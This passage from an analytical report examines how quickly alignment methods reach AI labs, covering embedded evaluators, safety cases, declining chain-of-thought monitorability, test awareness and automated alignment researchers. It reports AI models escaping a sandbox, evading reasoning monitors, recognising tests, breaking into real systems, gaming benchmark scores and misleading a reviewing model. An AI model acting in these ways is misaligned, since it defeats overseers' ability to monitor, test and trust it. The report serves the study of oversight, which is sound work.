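That autumn, Anthropic and OpenAI began letting some evaluators work inside the companies. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a METR team would have access similar to an employee's and would publish its own risk assessments. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organizations. Their work differs considerably, according to the terms they published and those Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

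| Evaluator at OpenAI | What it will examine | Some of the terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to subvert human control, and whether anyone could detect it | Six people for four months, with restricted staff contacts |
| Transluce | OpenAI's own tests for deception, manipulation and reward hacking | Six weeks from early December, with no publication of results on internal-only models |
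| METR | Misaligned behavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | METR sets its own priorities within the agreed access |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Findings go mainly to OpenAI's researchers |

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "employee-like access" in September. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), critics said the program fell well short of this. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, noted that no assessor could read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee OpenAI hasn't approved in advance contacts Apollo Research, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded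 Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* also states that its access isn't comparable to an employee's, though it includes raw reasoning and at least one internal-only model.

Both companies can ask evaluators to remove confidential material, which can leave an independent conclusion intact but hide the evidence that other researchers would want to build on. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but METR thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it aimed to remove information that could speed up other AI developers.

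That conflict is hard to avoid. The information needed to judge a model's risk can overlap with what a lab considers its most valuable secrets, a person with knowledge of past dealings told Reuters for *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026). The labs were also discussing whether to bar evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. Such a rule would protect trade secrets but close one of the few routes by which safety knowledge could pass between labs.

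Embedded evaluation can still shorten the lag for some work. Goodfire's findings will go straight to the researchers who can act on them. Transluce may run some of its own tests on OpenAI's models, so a new concealment test could reach an unreleased model within weeks if Transluce chose to use it. OpenAI also has a reason to act quickly on bad results, because the principles that Constantin (2026) describes in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* give the company time to fix problems before assessors publish them. Most researchers have no connection to an embedded evaluator, but a funder can expect a shorter lag for a project that such an evaluator wants to use than for one that has to approach a lab alone.

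### Safety cases as an approval step

Labs may also be reintroducing some of the approvals that concentration removes. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines safety cases, which other safety-critical industries already use, as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. It called full safety cases an aspiration and acknowledged that making them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power would be hard.

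As in drug approval, the developer has to produce evidence before it may proceed. The main difference is that the AI company makes the decision itself, while a drug company can't overrule its regulator. Under the 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal advisory group recommends safeguards, the company's leaders accept or reject the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the decision.

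Even so, an internal step can delay a release. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reported on September 1 that Astra was the first of its models to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity, which meant it needed stronger safeguards. Four weeks later, OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra because it "didn't quite meet the bar," according to the company's head of safety systems.

Outside reviews give a rough idea of how much time a more independent approval step might add. The two OpenAI pilots with a stated length last six weeks and four months. METR's review of the risk from Anthropic's models as of July 15 came out on November 5, nearly four months later. Neither company has made its releases wait for these reviews. If a lab did, the delay would probably be between six weeks and four months, assuming the review didn't find a serious problem. That is much shorter than the 5 to 23 years of testing in the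 medical timelines. But the median lag of the adopted alignment methods was only four months, so a four-month review would double it.

A new alignment method might not need its own approval. Regulators judge each drug separately, but a safety case covers a whole model, including every method used to train it, so those methods would all share one delay. However, a lab might become more reluctant to change its training late in the process if that meant revising the safety case.

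Safety cases could also speed up the adoption of tests. One claim that Apollo Research will examine is that OpenAI's training didn't give models an incentive to subvert human control. A lab that wants to defend such a claim needs good evidence, and a reliable test for concealment would supply some. Labs might therefore be more willing to adopt the results of the funder's project than they would have been a few years ago.

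Law could eventually make this process more like drug approval. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a separate governance framework that links its practices to California's law on frontier AI and the European Union's code of practice. It has also backed mandatory national safety requirements and California bills on independent assessments and standards for AI auditors. An outside body that could block releases would lengthen the lag for each model, but it could shorten the gap between labs by requiring them all to meet the same standard.

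### Whether organizations still set the pace

Some researchers doubt that short technical lags matter much. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) accept that advanced AI will transform society, but argue that the speed of human and organizational change will limit the pace more than progress in capabilities will. Institutions have to change how they work before they can use a new ability well. Two of the three developed this view in the Knight First Amendment Institute's 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, which compares AI to electricity and the internet.

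The argument is convincing for alignment work that depends on many organizations. Most people encounter AI through banks, media companies and other businesses that build on a lab's model. If a method requires each business to monitor its AI agents or restrict what they can do, adoption will be much more like adoption in medicine, with thousands of separate decisions and a need for trained staff. A funder shouldn't assume a shorter lag for such a project just because a few companies build the models.

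The argument applies less clearly inside a lab. Kapoor and colleagues are writing about society, and businesses that use a model don't have to do anything when the lab changes its post-training. Labs do have organizational delays, as the embedded evaluators show. Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made the promise publicly on September 12. OpenAI announced its agreements on November 16, and Transluce was due to start in early December, about twelve weeks after the promise. The fuller assessment that OpenAI and Transluce plan won't begin until 2027.

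Twelve weeks is slow for a lab that can train a model on new data in days, but it is quick compared with the ten years between policy and roll-out for the depression therapy. So in a lab too, people may wait longer for a decision than for an experiment, but the wait is weeks or months if the lab wants the method. When a lab doesn't want a method, outsiders usually can't tell whether the obstacle is organizational or technical. For example, nobody has shown that debate is ready for use and that the labs are merely slow to adopt it.

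### Why the adjustment is smaller for defense

Defense shares most of the features that distinguish AI labs from medicine. A national military is the main buyer of its weapons, a few large suppliers build them, and much of the work is secret. The military can adopt a new missile without persuading thousands of independent users to accept it.

Limiting adoption to a few companies could therefore take little time off the defense figures. The 11-year average for major weapons, for example, leaves out most of the time spent deciding to buy and all of the roll-out beyond the first units. A lab can copy a finished model at almost no cost, while a weapon needs factories, but that advantage of software over hardware doesn't depend on how few labs there are.

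In some respects an outside alignment researcher is worse off than a military supplier. A defense ministry tells its suppliers what it needs, pays them to develop it, and can require the same feature from all of them. It can also examine their work, as the US Department of Defense did for Project Hindsight. AI has several competing labs instead of a single buyer, and each can keep its methods from the others. An outside researcher may have to guess what a lab wants, develop it without the lab's best models, and then persuade each lab separately to adopt it.

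For a method that a lab develops for its own models, the funder can replace most of the decision and roll-out years in a medical lag, typically about seven and a half, with a few months. The same method saves little or no time compared with a defense lag counted from the start of a program. A method developed outside the labs still saves much of that time relative to medicine if a lab wants it, but it may take longer than a comparable defense project to find its first buyer.

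## Adjusting for models that keep changing

A chemist who began work on a blood pressure drug in 1980 could assume that patients in 2000 would have much the same bodies as the people in the first trials, but an alignment researcher can't make a similar assumption about AI models. *Model deprecations*, Anthropic's schedule for retiring old models, implies that the company launched eight versions of Claude Opus between May 2025 and September 2026, about one every ten weeks. Anthropic retired the first two 12 to 13 months after launch.

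Some of those versions were probably small updates, so model generations are a better unit than version numbers. A generation is a new frontier model or model family that replaces the previous one. Even if each generation lasts nine months, four will arrive during a three-year research project.

Model turnover can lengthen a research lag in three ways. Researchers may have to wait until a model shows the problem they want to study. Their findings about one generation of models may not hold for the next. A method that works on one model may also fail on a new one, in which case part of the lag starts again. A project can face any one of these delays without the others, so each needs its own estimate.

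### Waiting for a model that shows the problem

The labs have long argued that safety research depends on advanced models. In 2023, Anthropic said the need to study frontier systems was a major reason it existed, and Altman wrote that OpenAI's best safety work had come from its most capable models. If this were true of most alignment research, many good ideas would have to wait for a capable enough model.

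A 2026 analysis checked this claim against the published record. It drew 521 papers and blog posts from three annual reviews of AI safety research, all published between 2019 and 2025. An AI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, was able to score 477 of them on how much their main result depended on the most capable models of the time.

| What the main result needed | Share of the 477 |
|---|---|
| No experiments on AI models | 12.4% |
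| Only models behind the frontier | 52.0% |
| Weaker models were enough, but stronger ones improved the work | 32.9% |
| A frontier model | 2.7% |

So 64.4 percent of the contributions needed either no model or only a weaker one, and only 13 needed a frontier model. All 43 theory papers fell into the first two rows, as did 86.5 percent of those on the internal workings of models, but 62.5 percent of the papers on evaluations fell into the third. Research on controlling and monitoring untrusted models needed a frontier model most often, in 8.9 percent of cases, probably because a weak model can't make a realistic attempt to escape supervision. Among the most-cited quarter of all the papers, the share was 7.3 percent, also above the overall figure.

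These labels are rough. A hand check of ten papers matched the AI's labels on only five. All the disagreements were by one level, and none involved a paper that either the AI or the hand check had labeled as needing a frontier model, so the check can't confirm the 2.7 percent. The figure does seem to be small, since reclassifying 100 of the papers under three versions of the instructions gave shares from 0 to 5 percent. But the sample leaves out unpublished work inside the labs, where dependence on frontier models is probably most common.

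The analysis is also less useful for estimating a lag because it leaves out ideas still waiting for a model. A paper on how models behave can usually appear only after some model shows the behavior. The scores also measure how far behind the frontier researchers could work, not how long they had to wait. Anthropic's blackmail study, for example, counts as possible without a frontier model because weaker models also resorted to blackmail, but nobody could have run it in 2019, when no language model could manage a company's email. The share of papers in the first two rows fell from 88 percent before 2023 to 61 percent in 2023, soon after capable chat models arrived, so some of the field may have been waiting for them.

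In *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), describes progress on alignment as closely intertwined with general progress in AI. For example, researchers couldn't read a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehavior until there were models that reasoned in writing. Pachocki also doubts that anyone can soon develop a satisfactory theory of how models generalize without help from more powerful AI, so a project that needs such a theory could face a long wait.

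Some problems appear without warning. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) describes an internal model that could work alone for very long periods. Earlier models usually stopped when they reached the limits of their sandbox, the closed environment they run in. This one spent an hour finding a way out to post its results on a public website, although its instructions were to post them only to the company's Slack. OpenAI's existing tests had not caught such failures, and the company paused access to the model.

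Most projects, then, need no added waiting time. Before assuming the same for the concealment test, the funder should ask whether any current model conceals things in the way the test is meant to catch. Researchers can start with a model they have trained to hide something. But if the concern is a model that learns to hide things skillfully without being taught to, the last part of the work may have to wait until such a model exists.

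### How long evidence lasts

A new generation of models can make a research result out of date. The clearest case is monitoring a model's written reasoning, or chain of thought. When OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1-preview, in September 2024, it hid the reasoning from users. According to Pachocki, the main purpose was to avoid any pressure to train the reasoning. A model rewarded only for its results has no direct incentive to leave bad intentions out of its reasoning.

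*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (July 2025), written by researchers from many labs, warned early on that chain-of-thought monitoring was a fragile opportunity. More reinforcement learning might make the reasoning harder to read, and new designs might let models reason without words.

The first broad measurements were nevertheless reassuring. In December 2025, OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* used a set of 13 evaluations and found that most frontier reasoning models were "fairly monitorable". Reading their reasoning revealed far more than watching only their actions and answers. In two training runs, reinforcement learning at the scale of the time did not meaningfully reduce monitorability, but OpenAI warned that this might not hold at a much larger scale.

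It lasted less than nine months. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reported a "substantial decrease" from earlier models. Astra could do more without writing any reasoning down, and it had more control over what it did write. This control grew during reinforcement learning. When testers told the model to evade the monitors, it sometimes succeeded.

Reading the reasoning was still useful. OpenAI found no sign that Astra could hide complicated reasoning inside innocent-looking text, so misbehavior that takes a lot of thought would probably still leave traces. It also extended its monitoring to cover all of Astra's work with tools. But if later generations show similar declines, OpenAI expects to lose much of its confidence that its current systems can detect many kinds of misbehavior. OpenAI's November follow-up, *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model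 lifecycle?* (2026), linked the decline to better pretraining, reinforcement learning and training on text that models had written. All three are ordinary ways of improving a model, and OpenAI concluded that its models will become harder to monitor as they grow more intelligent.

In medicine, a nine-month-old finding is still new. But here, a funder who relied on the December result would have been out of date by the following autumn, even though the researchers had measured carefully and stated the limits of their findings.

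### Models that recognize tests

Tests of behavior have a related weakness, because a model that can tell it is being tested may not behave as well in real use. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured this ability in 12 models. The researchers collected 746 records of AI conversations and tasks, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked each model to identify which records came from tests.

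They scored the answers on a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is a perfect separation of tests from real use. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. Within each family of closed models, the newest did best:

| Family | Scores, from older to newer models |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | 0.76, 0.88, 0.89 |
| OpenAI | 0.78, 0.80, 0.83 |
| Google | 0.76, 0.87 |

Newer models may easily recognize a test that seemed realistic to earlier ones. Li and colleagues recommend publishing a measure of how recognizable a test is along with its results, because a safety case that relies on an easily recognized test has to allow for the model behaving differently in real use.

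The scores measure how well models recognize tests when asked directly, not how often they notice a test unprompted or whether they then behave differently. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) found that different measures of test recognition were barely correlated in open models, so a high score on one is a poor predictor of the others.

Apollo Research had only three days to examine Astra before its release. In a simulated research task, Astra falsified data in 0.17 percent of runs, compared with 36 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. But in 41.1 percent of samples across Apollo's tests, at one setting for reasoning effort, Astra wrote in its reasoning that it might be in a test, up from 27.7 percent for the older GPT-5.5. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehavior were not substantial evidence for or against Astra's alignment.

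Anthropic ran into the same difficulty after several Claude models broke into real systems during cybersecurity tests. The instructions told the models that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected the tests to the internet. Anthropic had not anticipated this situation in its testing before release. In a simulated version built afterward, Claude Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, compared with about 30 percent for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The newer models acted harmfully only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated, so Anthropic was cautious about applying the result to the real world.

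Tests can also become too easy. OpenAI dropped two of its tests for malicious instructions hidden in documents and web pages because recent models almost always passed. *Seoul Alignment Workshop 2026* (2026), an account by the research group FAR.AI of a meeting it held in July, gives an example from biology. Samira Nedungadi of SecureBio AI said that the latest models match or beat human experts on many tests that such experts wrote and graded. Her group now asks models to predict the results of unpublished experiments, which takes more work than writing another set of questions.

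No single replacement solves all these problems. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes a combination of fixed tests, monitoring during training and use, and deliberate attempts to provoke bad behavior, each with its own gaps.

### What survives a new generation

Some alignment research stays useful for more than a year. Learning from human preferences has been used in every generation of models since InstructGPT. Pachocki still describes a version of it as a core part of how companies make AI assistants. In this version, they reward a model for actions that fit a preference model, a written specification or a constitution.

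Much of the original method has changed. In the 2017 experiments, people chose between video clips, whereas AI systems now do most of the judging. The basic procedure lasted because it doesn't depend on a particular model's weaknesses and a lab can repeat it on each new model with new data.

But long use doesn't prove that a method is good enough. Pachocki calls this kind of training brittle because it relies on the model to apply what it learned to situations the training didn't cover. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face's systems kept to a rule against manipulating people but ignored other limits that the same values should have implied.

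Training against attacks has also carried over from one model to another. OpenAI uses automated attackers to find prompts that make a model misbehave, then trains the model to resist them. It extended this approach from GPT-5.6 Sol to Astra, and the rate at which the model resisted instructions hidden in outside material rose from 96.23 to 99.79 percent. Astra also did well against attackers that OpenAI had kept out of training. This is better evidence of durability than success against familiar attacks, although later attackers could still do better.

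Some weaknesses also persist from one model generation to the next, so older research on them remains relevant. At the Seoul workshop, Stephan Rabanser of Princeton reported that accuracy had risen steadily across recent generations while reliability stayed nearly flat. For example, models still made mistakes when someone reworded a request.

A funder can use this pattern when choosing projects. A procedure that a lab can rerun on any model is likely to stay useful longer than a measurement of one model's behavior. A test falls in between, because the lab can keep running it even after a good score has stopped meaning much.

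### Rebuilding a method

Suppose adapting a method to a new model takes 12 months, and a generation that breaks the method arrives every 9 months. The adapted version is ready three months after the next model has broken it, so the researchers never catch up.

If only one generation in four breaks the method, the breaks come 36 months apart. Researchers spend 12 months adapting the method after each break, and it then works for 24 months, or two-thirds of the time. The method goes from useless to mostly usable only because new models break it less often.

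Breaks will come at irregular intervals. In the table, each new generation has the same independent chance of breaking the method, and researchers restart the adaptation if another break comes before they finish. Generations still arrive every nine months.

| Time needed to adapt | Every generation breaks it | Half of generations break it | One in four breaks it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | Never usable | Usable 42% of the time | 69% |
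| 6 months | 33% | 67% | 83% |
| 3 months | 67% | 83% | 92% |

Making a method quicker to adapt can help as much as making it more robust. If every new generation of models breaks the method, cutting the time to adapt it from 12 months to 3 makes it usable 67 percent of the time. Leaving that time at 12 months but lowering the chance that a generation breaks the method to one in four gives almost the same result. The funder could therefore ask for a concealment test that researchers can quickly recalibrate, even if nobody can promise that it will work unchanged on the next model.

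Access also matters, because a lab can start adapting a method before it releases the new model. With a four-month head start, even the hopeless method in the first example would work for one month in every nine. An outside researcher who has to wait for the release has no head start and may finish just as the model is retired. Twelve months of adaptation would have taken up almost all the time that Claude Opus 4 was publicly available. Anthropic lists the loss of models for ongoing and comparative studies among the downsides of retiring them.

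New generations of models can also interrupt a project before its method has reached any lab. In the three-year project mentioned earlier, four generations would arrive before the planned end. If each had a one-in-four chance of breaking the method, the project would have about a 32 percent chance of finishing without a break. On average there would be one break, which could lengthen the lag by as much as a year, and possibly more if another break followed during the extra work.

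Rebuilding usually reuses some earlier work. When OpenAI paused its long-running model, it turned the model's failures into new tests and trained the model to retain instructions for longer. It also added a monitor that checks whole sequences of actions, because steps that seem harmless separately can add up to something a user would forbid. By July 2026 it had restored limited access. The idea and much of the existing safety work were still usable, so OpenAI had to repeat only part of the method-building and testing stages.

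The hardest number to estimate is the chance that a new model will break a test method. Reading models' written reasoning seems to have become much less effective once in the two years from o1-preview to Astra, and even then it was still of some use. One case can't give a reliable rate, so it is more informative to ask what each method depends on. A concealment test that reads a model's reasoning depends on the model having to write its plans down, and OpenAI expects that to become less true. A test based on staged situations depends on the model not recognizing that they are staged. If a test reads the model's internal activity, researchers will have to refit it for each new model, but they can plan for that work.

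### Moving targets in medicine and defense

Medicine has a few targets that change almost as quickly as AI models. Influenza viruses evolve so fast that the World Health Organization recommends strains for new vaccines twice a year, once for each hemisphere. Manufacturers then need about six months to produce the doses, and the virus may change again in that time. In the 2014–15 season, the main strain in the United States had drifted from the one in the vaccine, and the vaccine reduced the risk of a doctor's visit for flu by only about 19 percent.

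Updating a vaccine each year for new strains is still far quicker than developing a new one, because regulators don't require another large trial. They rely on an established production process and limited checks of the new version. A lab could treat an alignment method the same way, approving the procedure once and then checking only what has changed in each model. This would be risky if a new model differed in a way the checks didn't cover, as OpenAI's long-running model did.

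Some antibiotics stay effective much longer than others. Doctors began using methicillin in 1959 against bacteria that penicillin no longer killed, and researchers reported resistant strains about two years later. Vancomycin reached the market around the same time, but resistance to it didn't become a serious problem until the late 1980s.

Using antibiotics helps create resistance, because the bacteria that survive treatment multiply. Something similar can happen when a lab trains a model against a detector. At the Seoul workshop, Chris Cundy of FAR.AI described experiments in which researchers penalized a model whenever a detector found signs of deception in its internal activity. Stronger penalties mostly taught the model to hide the deception, although at some settings they produced honest work. A concealment test may therefore stay useful longer if the lab uses it only to check models,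 not to train them.

Labs have one advantage over doctors because they make the models they study. They can examine a new generation before its release and try to preserve the features their methods depend on. OpenAI's December 2025 study found that a smaller model that reasons for longer can match a larger one that reasons briefly, while being easier to monitor. But this approach takes more computing power and loses some ability, which a lab in close competition may not want to accept.

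In defense, a changing target is normal because the opponent tries to defeat each new weapon. In July 1943, British bombers began dropping strips of metal foil that filled German radar screens with false echoes. The Germans responded by fitting their night fighters with a longer-wavelength radar that the strips didn't disrupt. The British found an effective answer only after a German crew mistakenly landed in England in July 1944 with the new radar on board.

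Historical defense lags probably already include some time spent adapting to a changing threat. Project Hindsight compared newer weapons with the older ones they replaced, and an opponent's progress was one reason to replace them. An 11-year program also leaves time to revise plans as the threat changes. But these lags don't include upgrades made after a weapon's first use.

The lag is therefore likely to be longer than in most of medicine, but how much longer depends on the project. For theory, or for a training procedure that labs can rerun on each model, the difference may be close to zero. For the concealment test, a reasonable starting point is to add a year for each model generation that is likely to break the test before adoption, or less if researchers can adapt it quickly. Relative to defense, the funder should add only the part of that time that exceeds a weapon's usual redesign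 time, which may be a few months or nothing.

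## Adjusting for AI that does the research

Keeping a method working through several model generations would cost much less if AI agents did the repeated work, and some already can. An automated alignment researcher is an AI agent that proposes, runs and scores alignment experiments with little human help. In two experiments at Anthropic in 2026, such agents found better training methods within days. But they save time only on the parts of a project they can do, so a funder has to work out how much of the lag comes from those parts.

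### Ten alignment failures

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner had agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 try to reduce ten kinds of misbehavior. These included deception, reward hacking, sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief) and compliance with jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safety training. For each failure, the agents trained a small open model with roughly 2 to 7 billion parameters. Public benchmarks already existed for all ten, so the agents could check whether a method worked without asking a person.

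Four agents first wrote a survey of earlier research. Five others then worked in parallel on one failure at a time. Each read the survey and a shared table of results, chose a method, and described it in a short paper before seeing how well it worked. After a monitoring model approved the code, the agent had about 30 minutes on one GPU to train the target model, and a separate program scored the result. The agents shared their findings and code and repeated the cycle until the scores stopped improving, for up to 48 hours.

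The score on each benchmark was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

share of gap closed = (score after training − score before) ÷ (perfect score − score before)

For example, a method that raised a score from 40 to 70 out of 100 closed half the gap. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of this share across three to five benchmarks. This mean multiplies the shares together before taking a root, so a method that made no progress on one benchmark scored zero overall. The researchers also rejected any method that clearly lowered the model's performance in math, general knowledge or following instructions, and barred the agents from copying a stronger model's answers.

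Anthropic reports that the best methods closed 26 to 96 percent of the gap, depending on the failure. For all ten failures, the top method also improved the score on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The methods chosen for further testing still worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger than those the agents had trained, and they usually also worked in simulated conversations designed to provoke misbehavior. In separate week-long runs, agents reduced all ten failures together in open models with 32 and 72 billion parameters.

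### The comparison with human researchers

Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 researchers, who had worked in AI safety for 2.5 years on average and had each published on at least one of the failures. Each researcher had up to eight hours to develop an idea. The ideas covered seven of the ten failures. On all seven, the agents' best method beat the best human idea, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. The researchers were paid $150 an hour, while an agent's language model cost about $4 an hour, not counting GPUs.

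The comparison is uneven because the researchers never saw how their ideas performed and couldn't revise them, whereas the agents' result is the best of roughly 150 attempts. Picking the highest of many noisy scores also makes the winner look better than it is. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both passed the capability check and scored above zero, so the agents had little to beat. On the other four, the agents took 8.6 hours on average to beat the human ideas. Researchers at frontier labs might have proposed better methods, given more time and stronger incentives.

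The average human result doesn't show how well the best people did. On deception, the agents closed 85 percent of the gap, while proposals from six researchers closed 20 percent on average. But Anthropic puts the agents' best method only about 20 percent ahead of the best human proposal.

The agents did about as well in 30 runs where they chose their own direction as in 30 that started from a researcher's idea. They still relied on human ideas, because every run began with the published literature and they mostly refined what they found there. For sycophancy, 98 percent of their methods used one published technique, which trains a model on answers of its own that don't give in to the user.

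Chen and colleagues see the result as support for a division of labor in which people choose or build the benchmarks, agents search for promising methods, and people refine those methods. The 6.4 hours cover only the search, not the years in which researchers identified the ten failures, worked out how to measure them, and published the techniques that the agents improved.

### From small models to Claude

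The researchers also tried a version of the experiment on a frontier model. They gave Claude Sonnet 5 an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8, which had received some alignment training but not most of Anthropic's usual program. Sonnet 5 could create training data but not change the training method. It tested more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours. The best used about 2,400 training examples and closed 65 percent of the gap, while the released Opus 4.8 closed 72 percent.

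This suggests that agents could speed up some of the work just before a release. It doesn't show that they could replace a lab's alignment training, because the score covers only the ten failures that Sonnet 5 was trying to reduce. The study also didn't test whether the improvement would last through extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks.

A monitor found that the agents cheated in 39 of the 1,601 runs in the main experiment, or 2.4 percent. In 26 of these, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a higher score by chance. In ten, an agent built training data that imitated a benchmark, and in eight, an agent tried to mislead the reviewing model about a banned plan. Some runs involved more than one kind. Only one of the 39 runs reached the top three on its leaderboard, and none produced a method that the researchers reported.

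The monitor read the agents' written reasoning, which often stated their plans openly. OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than earlier models, which suggests that this kind of monitoring could become less reliable. More frequent or better-hidden cheating would make every automated result slower to check.

### The earlier experiment

*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, had already tried automated researchers on a single open problem, which was how to train a strong model using only a weaker model's judgments. The weak model stands in for people who may one day have to supervise AI systems smarter than they are. A method scored 0 if the strong model was no better than its weak teacher, and 1 if it did as well as a model trained on the correct answers.

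Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached 0.23. Nine agents built on Claude Opus 4.6 then reached 0.97 in five days. The agents worked a combined 800 hours and cost about $18,000, or $22 per agent-hour. The $22 includes the computing power for training, unlike the $4 in the later experiment.

The agents developed their methods on a dataset of chat preferences, and the methods didn't always work on other tasks. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that the best method scored 0.94 on math and 0.47 on coding, but the second-best made the coding results worse. When the researchers tried one of the leading methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system, the gain was half a point, too small to distinguish from noise. The researchers suspect they set up this early trial poorly. They also found that the agents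 tended to exploit features of the particular models and data they were given.

Some agents also exploited the scoring. On math problems, one agent noticed that the most common answer was usually right, so it ignored the weak teacher and told the strong model to choose that answer. Others changed one prediction at a time and watched the score to work out the hidden answers. None of the researchers had predicted these tricks. Anthropic disqualified the entries. It also noted that the problem was unusually well suited to automation because it had a single objective score.

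### Success on everyday research tasks

Laboratory experiments with clear scores may give too favorable a picture of agents' ability. OpenAI has estimated how often agents finish the tasks its own researchers hand them, without any human help. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the figures that the company published in November:

| Time the task would take a person | March 2026 | October 2026 |
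|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Success also varied by task. Between August and mid-October, agents succeeded 79 percent of the time at monitoring training runs for problems, but only 25 percent at writing the code that runs finished models for users. OpenAI cautioned that researchers may have changed which tasks they delegated, so the rise between March and October doesn't measure the improvement in the agents alone.

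An agent that succeeds at 46 percent of tasks can save less time than it seems to. Suppose a task would take a researcher three hours, checking the agent's attempt takes half an hour, and the researcher has to do the whole task if the attempt fails. The researcher spends 2.1 hours per task on average, so the work goes about 1.4 times as fast. If checking takes an hour and a half, using the agent saves no time.

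People also still make most of the larger decisions. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reported that very little of what its agents wrote was high-level planning. In the preceding six months, people had to intervene at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks.

### What speeds up first

*Three types of automated alignment work* (Cotton-Barratt, 2026) divides alignment work into empirical research, conceptual research and direct work. Empirical research runs experiments toward a given aim, such as finding which training method reduces deception. Conceptual research works out what the aim should be and how to measure it. Direct work makes a particular model more aligned, for example by checking its training data or supervising it during training.

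Empirical research is likely to speed up first. It needs nearly the same skills as research on making AI more capable, which labs are already automating, and experiments give agents quick feedback. Both of Anthropic's experiments were mainly empirical research. Some direct work is also already automated, such as Constitutional AI, which has used AI judgments to train models since 2022. The trial in which Sonnet 5 improved an early Opus 4.8 took this kind of work further.

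Conceptual research is harder to automate because there is no reliable signal that an idea is an improvement. Cotton-Barratt counts benchmark design as conceptual research. Researchers usually design benchmarks alongside their experiments and often find this the hardest part. But agents could become very good at experiments without becoming good at deciding what to measure.

A test by METR supports this distinction. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The first result matters for the funder's project because a concealment test is a new evaluation. Agents may become able to run such a test thousands of times before they can design a good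 one.

Africa (2026), in *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?*, made a similar forecast in March. Africa expected AI to take over nearly all well-specified technical work in alignment within 6 to 12 months, but to bring only about a twofold improvement in turning vague concerns into precise questions, with no large jump within 18 months. An example of the second kind of work is defining deception precisely enough that researchers can be confident a test measures it. Africa acknowledged that there was little numerical evidence on this kind of work, so the twofold figure is an informed guess.

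AI may speed up some parts of mathematical theory more than others. Africa expected theory to lag behind experimental work by 6 to 12 months. But The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) describes how OpenAI released mathematical results from an internal model in October, along with formal versions of many of the proofs. A computer can check every step of a formal proof, so an agent gets clear feedback, as it does from a benchmark in an experiment. Once someone has posed a precise question in the theory of agents, AI might therefore answer it much sooner than that field's record of more than 11 years without adoption would suggest.

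Checking a proof still takes work when it isn't written in a formal language. The day after the release, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised 14 others. A formal proof rules out errors in the reasoning, but a computer can't confirm that the theorem addresses the property people care about. A proof that an agent will accept correction is useful only if its definition of correction covers what people would try to do.

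### Calculating a partial speed-up

A funder can combine these uneven effects by dividing the length of each stage by its own speed-up and adding up the results:

new lag = (stage 1 ÷ speed-up 1) + (stage 2 ÷ speed-up 2) + …

The overall speedup is the old lag divided by the new one, a relationship computer engineers call Amdahl's law. The table applies it to a three-year project in which AI makes the thinking twice as fast and the experiments ten times as fast.

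| Stage | Months before | Speed-up | Months after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forming the idea and deciding how to measure success | 12 | 2 | 6 |
| Making the method work and testing it | 12 | 10 | 1.2 |
| A lab's decision to adopt it | 6 | None | 6 |
| Waiting for the next model's training and release | 6 | None | 6 |
| Total | 36 | | 19.2 |

The project finishes 1.9 times as fast, even though the experiments go ten times as fast, because the adoption decision and the training schedule haven't changed. Those two steps now take up 12 of the 19.2 months, or 63 percent of the lag, compared with a third before. OpenAI similarly expects that as automation progresses in its own research, the tasks hardest to automate will take up more of researchers' effort and become the bottlenecks.

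Further gains therefore have to come from somewhere else:

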